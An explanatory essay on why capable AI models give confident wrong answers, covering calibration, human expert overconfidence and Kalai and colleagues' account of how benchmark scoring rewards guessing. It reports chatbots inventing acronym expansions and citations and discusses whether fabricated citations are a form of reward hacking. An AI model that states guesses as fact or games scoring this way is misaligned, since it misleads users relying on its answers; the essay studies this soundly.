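# Confident errors from capable AI models, and how to check the claims that matter

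## What an overconfident answer is

Large language models are programs that write text, and the products built on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject in smooth, assured prose. (The word "model" commonly covers both the program and the product.) Some of those answers are false, and they tend to read just like the true ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. All three made up an answer. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude gave the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

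PGGB actually stands for PanGenome Graph Builder. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) describes it as genetics software that aligns many genomes with one another and builds a single graph of how they vary. None of the three chatbots searched the web, where they would probably have found it. Kalai and colleagues would expect a reliable human assistant to say "I don't know" or ask where the letters came from, but none of the chatbots did either. The example is worth examining, but one question put once to three models that are now a year old isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

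All three answers were fluent, meaning that they read smoothly and naturally, which a text can do whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Usually nothing looks wrong, even though the word "hallucination" suggests a visible malfunction. Claude's answer is a partial exception, because the fund's name contains no word beginning with B. Anyone who matched the initials against the question would have caught the error without looking anything up. The other two expansions are also false, but they fit the letters.

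Abstention means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". A hedge gives an answer but marks it as possibly wrong, with words such as "probably" or "I would guess". A wrong answer is a hedged error if it has such a marker and a confident error if it doesn't. If DeepSeek had written "I'm not sure, but it might be Perfect Guard Group Buy", the expansion would have been no more accurate, but the reader would have had a reason to look it up.

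Some phrases look like hedges but express no doubt about whether the answer is true. ChatGPT's reply began by saying that PGGB "can stand for different things depending on context", which expresses doubt only about which meaning the user wants. The sentence then presented the invented expansion as one of the most common, adding a second falsehood without weakening the first. Claude's "most commonly" had the same effect. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help either, because it applies equally to every answer and so can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

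The terms "hallucination" and "confident error" overlap, but a hallucination is a single false statement by a model, while a confident error is a whole answer that is wrong, whether it comes from a model or a person. A correct answer can therefore contain a hallucination, as when a model names the right drug for a condition but cites a clinical trial that never took place. The false citation harms someone who copies it into a report, but not someone who only wanted the name of the drug.

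### From the 2022 warning to the present

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, the first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The World Economic Forum (2022) repeated the warning that December. OpenAI's list also said that the model could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight rewording of the question, so its abstentions were not fully reliable either.

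The same announcement also showed some progress. OpenAI asked two models about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. The older one, InstructGPT, wrote that Columbus had come that year and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models, but that even the best models still hallucinate.

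The biggest changes since 2022 are in how many people depend on the answers and how hard the questions are. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, as Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. But models still state falsehoods. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a deliberately hard test of factual recall, the most accurate model gets 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

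A model can be good at mathematics and still state guesses confidently. Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to how developers train and score models, and nothing in their account implies that it should stop as models get better at mathematics.

### Three properties that readers run together

How well an answer reads, how likely it is to be true, and how sure it sounds are separate properties. The PGGB answers were fluent, false and sure. The Riemann proof makes a useful contrast, because it is true and hardly anyone can read it. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it basically incomprehensible and puts its length at 60,000 pages. (The figure of 250,000 pages that first circulated was, by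 Alpöge's own account, a joke.)

Mathematicians accepted the proof without reading it through, and their confidence didn't depend on how it read. The people who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the result in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release. Human experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is short. Software then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

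There is also a readable guide to the argument, but it falls short of a proof. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote the 265-page document with help from three AI systems, aiming for the style of a classical paper. Its second version depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein labels it a work in progress and lists what is missing, so nobody need be misled. Still, a reader who chose between the two documents by readability would rely on the wrong one.

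How sure an answer sounds doesn't depend on how polished it is. A well-written sentence can express a great deal of doubt. The word "certain" adds to the confusion, as Raicu observes in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* (2024), written for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, because it can describe either a fact established beyond doubt or a person who feels sure. When a chatbot opens with "Certainly", it sounds like a person who feels sure, but readers can easily take it to mean that the answer is an established fact.

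Some experimental evidence suggests that readers confuse confidence with correctness. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a study in which people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The researchers added signs of high or low confidence to both correct and incorrect answers. Answers with high-confidence signs received an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those with low-confidence signs. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. Signs of confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did.

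Both effects are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which varied by about 0.9 around their averages, so they don't show that readers believe whatever sounds sure. It is arguably more worrying that people could barely tell whether an answer was right, which left room for a label to matter as much as it did.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) varied the rhetorical pattern of AI advice to people who were judging claims. Participants became more confident after advice in every pattern, including the patterns that did not make their judgments more accurate. Their favorite pattern produced no gain in accuracy that remained significant after statistical correction, and the pattern with the largest gain ranked in the middle of their preferences. Feeling better informed after reading an answer is therefore weak evidence of being better informed.

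### Calibration

Stated confidence is useful when it matches how often the source is right, which is called calibration. If a well-calibrated source says "I'm 80% sure" about a hundred different things, about eighty of those answers will be right. Chance alone will typically move the count by four or so in either direction, so 77 or 84 would be unremarkable, but sixty would show that the source is overconfident when it says "80% sure". Similarly, if weather forecasts are well calibrated, it should rain on roughly 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

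Accuracy is different from calibration, and a source can have either one without the other. Imagine a doctor who is right about 95 patients in a hundred and tells each of them "I'm about 60% sure". The doctor is very accurate but badly calibrated, in this case underconfident, and some patients will waste time and money confirming a correct diagnosis. A colleague who is right about 60 patients in a hundred and also says "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated but a much worse diagnostician. According to the review of earlier work in *It Matters How You Say It*, research on human judgment has found both accurate people who are poorly calibrated and moderately accurate people whose confidence is about right.

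A source is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy over a series of answers. One wrong answer at "80% sure" doesn't show overconfidence, because a well-calibrated source gets a fifth of those wrong. Calling a single answer overconfident means that it expresses more confidence than the source's record on such questions supports, so an overconfident answer can still be right. This is harder to judge for models than for weather forecasters, because most model answers come with no percentage, and the reader has to guess what probability "Of course!" implies.

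Suppose a source is right 90 times in a hundred and says "90% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its record, but that confidence doesn't help anyone find the ten wrong answers. To help, the source would have to sound less sure when it is wrong than when it is right. This ability is called discrimination, and it is often more valuable than calibration to someone deciding whether to act on a particular answer.

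### The unreliable expert

A capable AI model can be compared to an adviser who knows a great deal, replies at once, charges very little and is right nine times in ten. The tenth answer is wrong, but the adviser gives it in the same vocabulary and with the same detail, and is just as ready to explain it. The adviser doesn't intend to deceive, and shows no sign of having noticed anything different about the tenth question. Most people already rely on someone a little like this, perhaps a family doctor, a mechanic or an accountant. How far the comparison holds depends on how human experts err, and on whether their clients get warnings that a chatbot's users do not.

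An adviser who is right nine times in ten can still be worth consulting, because the realistic alternatives are also imperfect. The client's own guess may be right far less often, and hours of research can also lead to errors. Nine good answers can be worth a lot even with a bad one among them, provided that the bad one does not do more harm than the nine do good. That harm depends on how the answer is used, and can range from none, for a bad book title suggestion, to a death, for a wrong dose.

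The harder question is when to get a second opinion. Seeking one on every answer gives up much of what made the adviser attractive, but a client who never seeks one will sooner or later act on a wrong answer. It makes sense to check only some answers, and the client can't choose them by listening for hesitation, because this adviser never hesitates. The client has to decide on other grounds, such as how much harm a mistake would do and how reliable the adviser has been on similar questions.

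## What human experts teach, and where the comparison fails

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well human experts can tell their good answers from their bad ones, and the results vary widely by profession. Weather forecasters have a fairly accurate idea of how often they will be wrong. In one experiment, doctors were almost as sure of their diagnoses in cases they nearly always got wrong as in cases they got right about half the time.

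### How well experts know their own limits

The best-known study is by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years collecting and scoring predictions about politics and economics. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe the participants as some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 predictions. Each question had three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's 2005 book. A government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it, for instance, and the expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. (Published counts differ. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, while a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's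 later book, gives 82,361, probably by counting all three outcomes of every question.)

Tetlock scored both calibration and discrimination, so an expert couldn't do well on both by always giving every outcome the same probability. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. According to the review, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things didn't happen. Those two figures matter most to someone taking advice, because they cover the predictions in which the experts expressed almost no doubt.

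Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object to the common view that the study proved experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts struggled to beat both base rates (how often events of that kind usually happen) and people from other fields who answered the same questions. But the study never showed that they were no better than chance, and they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The same paper scores some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters rushed, so I wouldn't lean on either result alone.

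Style of thinking did separate the better forecasters from the worse. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after Isaiah Berlin's essay on thinkers who know one big thing. They applied a favorite idea to every subject and were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. The others, the foxes, drew on many sources and were happy to say "maybe". Foxes made more accurate forecasts and learned more from their mistakes. By Collins' account, after a surprising result they changed their opinions 59% as much as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Among these experts, sounding certain was if anything a bad sign, though audiences may not have recognized it as one. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of the 2005 book, Tetlock describes an inverse relationship between good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits.

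Medical questions usually have clearer answers than political ones, but doctors don't always know when they are wrong. *Bold and Wrong*, from CRICO, an insurer of Harvard-affiliated hospitals, discusses a 2013 experiment in which Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and after each stage the doctors listed their diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones, a drop of about nine tenths. Their average confidence fell by only about one ninth, from 7.2 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

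The misplaced confidence mattered because more confident doctors requested fewer additional tests, although doctors did ask for more reference materials on harder cases. The participants were volunteers from an online community reading about invented patients, and the researchers chose two of the cases for their difficulty, so the 5.8% figure does not show how often doctors are right in a clinic.

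Weather forecasters do much better. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) studied American forecasters who gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and concluded that they could do so reliably. A 1981 review of calibration research, reposted by Daily Speculations in *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), also calls them "quite well calibrated". Gardner and Tetlock (2011) rank them with professional bridge players, but compare forecasts beyond a week to flipping a coin. Forecasters can be well calibrated despite this limit if they know about it and say so.

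The usual explanation is feedback. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets this feedback hundreds of times a year. A doctor may never hear that a patient went elsewhere and got a different diagnosis. The professions differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. A later forecasting tournament offers some support for the feedback explanation. Its participants answered geopolitical questions with known deadlines, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. Training and teamwork together cut the excess to 1%.

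Users seldom give chatbots this kind of feedback, because most never report whether an answer was right. But developers can score chatbots on questions with known answers as often as they like.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers have used "overconfidence" for three different mistakes. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is an unjustified belief that one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers often measure overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a certain figure, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

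A model could avoid one of these mistakes and still make another. If a developer announces that its model beats most doctors on an exam, and it does, then nobody has overplaced the model. Its answer to a particular question may still sound far too sure, which is overprecision. (On single questions overprecision is hard to separate from overestimation, because being too sure of an answer also means overrating one's performance on it. The doctors' experiment has this ambiguity.)

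People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. But when they compare themselves with others, they tend to rate themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones. In one study that Moore and Healy describe, students put their chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6% on average, although the other student presumably knew no more about them.

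Moore and Healy can explain both patterns without assuming any vanity. People have only an imperfect sense of how they did on a quiz, so a sensible guess lies between the score they expected beforehand and the score that their gut feeling suggests:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × gut feeling

When students guess their own quiz scores, they put a larger weight w on what they expected if they have worse information about how they did. They know even less about how other people did, so w is larger still when they guess other people's scores. Suppose everyone expects 5 out of 10, and w is 0.3 for their own score and 0.6 for other people's (invented numbers). If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2, a typical student will guess 2.9 for herself and 3.8 for the others. She overestimates her score and also thinks she did worse than everyone else. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores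 9, she will guess 7.8 for herself and 6.6 for the others, so she underestimates her score and thinks she did better than everyone else.

Overprecision doesn't reverse in this way. Its size depends on how researchers ask the question, but Moore and Healy found no method that made people less sure than they should be.

Part of the hard-easy effect may come from how it is measured. Any error in stated confidence must be underconfidence for someone who gets every question right and overconfidence for someone who gets every question wrong. The psychologist Peter Juslin and two colleagues argued in 2000 that the effect almost disappears after correcting for such problems. Juslin had earlier argued that people are well calibrated when researchers pick questions at random from a natural environment, rather than for being tricky. So a deliberately hard test such as AA-Omniscience may make a model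 look more overconfident than it would on the questions most people ask.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Someone who knows no medicine hears two doctors disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how such a person could reasonably believe one doctor over the other. The person can hardly judge the medicine directly, because the doctors have so much more training. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also calls this route extremely unpromising, but proposes giving up on the problem as Goldman framed it. Goldman instead suggests judging the experts by five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. A chatbot user usually has one adviser rather than two rivals, but the same kinds of evidence bear on whether to believe it. Of the five, track records apply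 best to models, and arguments probably apply worst.

Goldman thinks that arguments can help a novice in two ways. The novice can check the steps of an argument that are within their reach. When the steps are beyond them, they may still see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. Checking steps works equally well on a model. A reader who knows no finance can notice that "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" doesn't fit the letters PGGB. Watching who answers objections works less well, because a model can produce a reply to almost any objection, and will often argue the other side just as readily if the user asks.

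Even among people, agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and uses probabilities to show why their agreement adds no evidence. Suppose that an expert endorses 80% of true claims of some kind and 20% of false ones. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, so a claim that started at 50% rises to 80%. If an equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the odds multiply by four again, which gives about 94%. A blind follower would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 80%. A second expert's agreement adds support only if, given what the first expert believes, the second would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false.

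Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers might matter, for instance, if they chose their guru carefully, because their choice is then some evidence that he is reliable. Either way, asking the same model again is a poor substitute for asking another expert, and even different models can share mistakes.

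Credentials are a form of agreement too, since a medical license means that established doctors examined someone and found them competent. But credentials can mislead, and Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. The nearest equivalent for a model is a score on a professional exam or an outside tester's rating, but the comparison holds only partly. An exam covers a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who pass have usually spent years learning the rest. For a model, we need separate evidence that the same score predicts performance on the rest of the job.

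Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman describes a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A model earns no fee for recommending a drug, but its developer sells a product and may profit when users like its answers, whether or not the answers are right. Interests therefore still matter, mostly the developer's, but comparing them won't usually help in choosing between two chatbots, because their developers have similar commercial interests.

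Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence available to novices. He argues that novices can judge whether an expert's past answers were right because many answers become easy to check later. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can also tell whether a technician's repair worked. With human experts, the main obstacle is getting the record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research an expert witness. With a model, a user can create a record on the spot by asking questions whose answers they already know, or build one by noting how past answers turned out.

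### Why fluency is evidence about people

Goldman mentions, with reservations, that answering objections quickly and smoothly is a further sign of expertise, since an expert who does so has probably met the objections before and thought them through. Talking like a specialist is a similar sign. People learn to talk like cardiologists over years of using the terms in front of colleagues who correct them, and they learn about hearts in the same years. A stranger who can discuss a difficult heart case in the right words has probably learned a good deal of cardiology, so it is reasonable to trust that person more on the subject.

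Suppose that 90% of cardiologists could keep up a fluent conversation about cardiology for ten minutes, and only 2% of other people could. Hearing someone do so would multiply the odds that they are a cardiologist by 45. If a model can keep up the same conversation equally well whether its answers are right or wrong, its fluency doesn't change the odds that a given answer is right. Even with people, fluency is better evidence of the speaker's general competence than of the truth of any particular statement.

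A model learns the specialist's style and a lot of medicine from the same text. But the style appears on every page of the cardiology literature, while the result of a small trial may appear only once, so the model can fully master the style without learning the result. Fluency used to be somewhat informative about models as well, because early ones wrote worse and also knew less. It is much less useful for comparing today's leading models, since they all write well.

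People can fake expertise too. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's observation that demeanor is especially untrustworthy where people pay a lot for it. But a human impostor has to work at the imitation, usually one field at a time, and a few follow-up questions may expose it, whereas a model can answer those questions in the same expert-sounding style.

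### Testing the comparison

Most human experts have a field, and a cardiologist asked about a will tells the patient to see a lawyer. A chatbot will usually answer medical and legal questions in the same tone, and nobody has marked where its competence ends. A closer human counterpart may be an expert who speaks outside their field, such as a famous physicist with opinions about nutrition. The physicist is as eloquent and self-assured about nutrition as about physics, but most of their knowledge doesn't apply to it.

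Tetlock's results complicate this, because his specialists struggled to beat the outsiders. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that in political and economic forecasting, more knowledge helps little beyond about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. But specialists are also bad at that kind of forecasting, whereas in heart surgery outsiders would do much worse than specialists.

People also tend to acquire skills in a familiar order. Anyone who can prove a hard theorem can add fractions, so one impressive success is evidence that a person can do many easier tasks. This inference is much riskier with models, which can help prove famous theorems and still give wrong answers to many of the factual questions on AA-Omniscience. A great mathematician would know far fewer of those answers but would probably leave most of the test blank.

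Human experts sometimes show that they are unsure by pausing, opening a reference book or calling a colleague, while a chatbot user sees only the doubt expressed in the text. But the doctors in the 2013 experiment reported nearly as much confidence on the cases they almost always got wrong as on the others, so experts, like AI models, can be confident when they are wrong. Listeners may also misread an expert's hesitation.

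A doctor who makes a bad mistake can be sued or lose their license, but a model loses nothing. Its developer can lose reputation and customers, which is a real incentive to reduce errors, but it works best on errors that somebody notices and reports. If a chatbot gives one person the wrong filing deadline, the developer will probably never hear of it. Human experts don't always face consequences for their errors either. Gardner and Tetlock complain that corporations and governments spend heavily on forecasts and hardly ever check them. They describe how the economist Kenneth Arrow warned the wartime US Army that its month-long weather forecasts were worthless, and was told that the commanding general knew this but "he needs them for planning purposes".

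Independent second opinions are usually easier to get from people than from chatbots. A patient can ask a doctor who trained elsewhere for a fresh examination, although both doctors may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Two chatbots may have learned from much of the same text, and users have little way to find out how much.

A family doctor's abilities also change little over a few months, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the product's name. The old model's track record then belongs to a model the user no longer consults. Goldman argues that people who train under proven experts probably acquire similar expertise, and one might reason the same way from a model to its successor. The successor will often be better on average, but it may be worse at a narrow skill that a particular user depends on.

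The strongest point in favor of models is that they are easy to test. Tetlock needed almost two decades to score his experts. Meyer and colleagues tested each doctor on only four cases, which reveal very little about an individual. For a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the typical sampling error on four cases is 15 percentage points. A tester can put 2,000 questions to a model, which brings the error below one point, and can put the same questions to its rivals. Hardly any patient has ever had a record like that for a doctor. But such a record is useful only to the extent that the test resembles the user's own questions. A score on 2,000 pharmacology questions is weak evidence about the same model's answers on inheritance law, and a hospital that tested a model would have to test it again once the developer changed it.

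## Why a capable model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and most tests give points for a lucky guess but none for an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give this as half of their explanation for confident falsehoods. The other half is a mathematical account of how the falsehoods first arise, at an earlier stage of training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which benefits if people see hallucination as fixable, but the proofs are public and mathematicians can check them.

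### What a model learns from text

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a huge body of text through a program that predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). They keep adjusting the program so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting program, called a base model, can write new text and give a probability to any sentence. Nobody has marked the training text as true or false.

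OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses pet photos to explain what such training can teach. With enough labeled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no program could learn to predict the birthday from a new photo, because there is no pattern linking the two. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns. Although people's birthdays follow no such pattern, a base model has still learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies one.

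### The link between writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can do the easier task in a crude way. Take the probability that it gives to a statement, and count the statement as "judged valid" if that probability is above a fixed cutoff. Then test these judgments on a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn in the same proportions as the training text and half of it plausible errors picked at random. The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the model judges wrongly. The theorem puts a floor under the share of the model's own writing that is wrong:

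error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − calibration gap

If a model misjudges 10% of the mixture, for example, at least 20% of what it writes will be wrong, less the two corrections.

The first correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no question, the correction would be so large that the formula would be uninformative.

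The second correction is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cutoff and their actual share of the text. A small difference means the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which concerns its internal probabilities, not any confidence it expresses in words. Pretraining tends to reduce this difference, because a model that assigned those statements too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by scaling their probabilities down or up.

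The factor of two comes from the cutoff, which is one divided by the number of plausible errors. An error above the cutoff has a probability greater than the cutoff in the model's output, but only half the cutoff in the test mixture. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The model can also misclassify a valid statement by giving it a probability below the cutoff. If the model is calibrated, it gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in the real text. Few of those statements are valid, and each has little probability, so most of the total goes to errors.

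The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and that users' prompts resemble those in the training text. Real text contains many mistakes, which should push error rates higher. The proof doesn't depend on the model's design, or even on whether it predicts one word at a time.

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so it seems to be a counterexample to the theorem. Vempala (2025) raises this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work. The theorem still holds because such a model matches the training text very badly, which makes its calibration gap large.

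### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The reasoning uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird is a species she hasn't recorded is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in a text appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text.

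The model has no information about those people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues' proof treats the dates as if they were chosen after training, since nothing the model has read depends on them. No method of judging such dates can beat a coin flip, so the misclassification rate on them is a half, and doubling it gives the full fifth.

The 20% is a share of mentions, so Einstein's birthday counts every time it appears. The figure also assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, so someone who mostly asks about obscure people should expect more errors. In the proof, an ideal model memorizes every fact in its training text, including those that appear only once, and errs only on facts that are missing from the text.

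The floor can also be well below 20% when there are fewer training examples. The full formula subtracts the half point for birthdays, the calibration gap and an allowance for chance of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With no calibration gap, the floor is about 19% for a billion examples and just under 8% for a million.

Developers would not solve the problem by adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text. A base model learns to produce the phrase about as often as it appears in the text, and the gaps in the writers' knowledge are different from the gaps in the model's.

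Estimating how many separate documents mention a fact helps in judging whether a model is likely to get it right. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals are mentioned so often. They are much more likely to get a date from a single obituary wrong, or a figure from the minutes of a town meeting. One answer can include both common and rare facts, so a model that correctly names the author of a famous novel may still invent the name of the printer. Human experts also remember common facts better than rare ones, but they usually know when they have never heard a fact, as a doctor would if asked for a stranger's birthday.

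Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a lower limit, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between hallucinations and facts seen once.

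### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers use human ratings and other feedback to turn the base model into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, reduces hallucination and could in principle eliminate it, because the finished model no longer has to match its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a trivial example, a program that has a list of stored answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

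Real assistants don't always do this. The same paper describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

The explanation that Kalai and colleagues offer is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that a guess is right, the expected scores are:

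guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average, because some possible answer always has a chance of being right. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a particular person's birthday. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would gain about ten points and state about 3,640 falsehoods, while one that admits ignorance would score zero.

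The 2025 paper examined ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the questions as written and then with an instruction to make a best guess every time.

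| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the original questions, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. An earlier comparison by OpenAI shows the same pattern, with a smaller gap in accuracy. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini moved ahead on accuracy, but only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

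Students bluff in exams because they face similar incentives, but most of them later encounter situations where bluffing does them more harm than admitting they don't know.

The mathematics shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under this scoring, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes two plausible ways the scoring could lead models to guess. Developers may use a benchmark's questions and scoring directly in training, or use the scores afterward to decide which model to release.

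Experimental evidence supports the first route. *KARL* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with rewards that only distinguished right answers from everything else. The model became more accurate, but it entirely stopped abstaining and hallucinated a lot.

The evidence from fabricated citations is less clear. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine to openly available models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after, and asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models. This is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting the data, that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The models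 may simply have learned to comply when asked for citations. Naboulsi concludes that the reward was "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, and I think that's right. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training, as *KARL* did for short factual answers.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

An old remedy for guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and call this an open rubric. A model can't set the right level of caution unless someone specifies how serious a mistake would be. An invented acronym, for example, usually does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

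Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L. This is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

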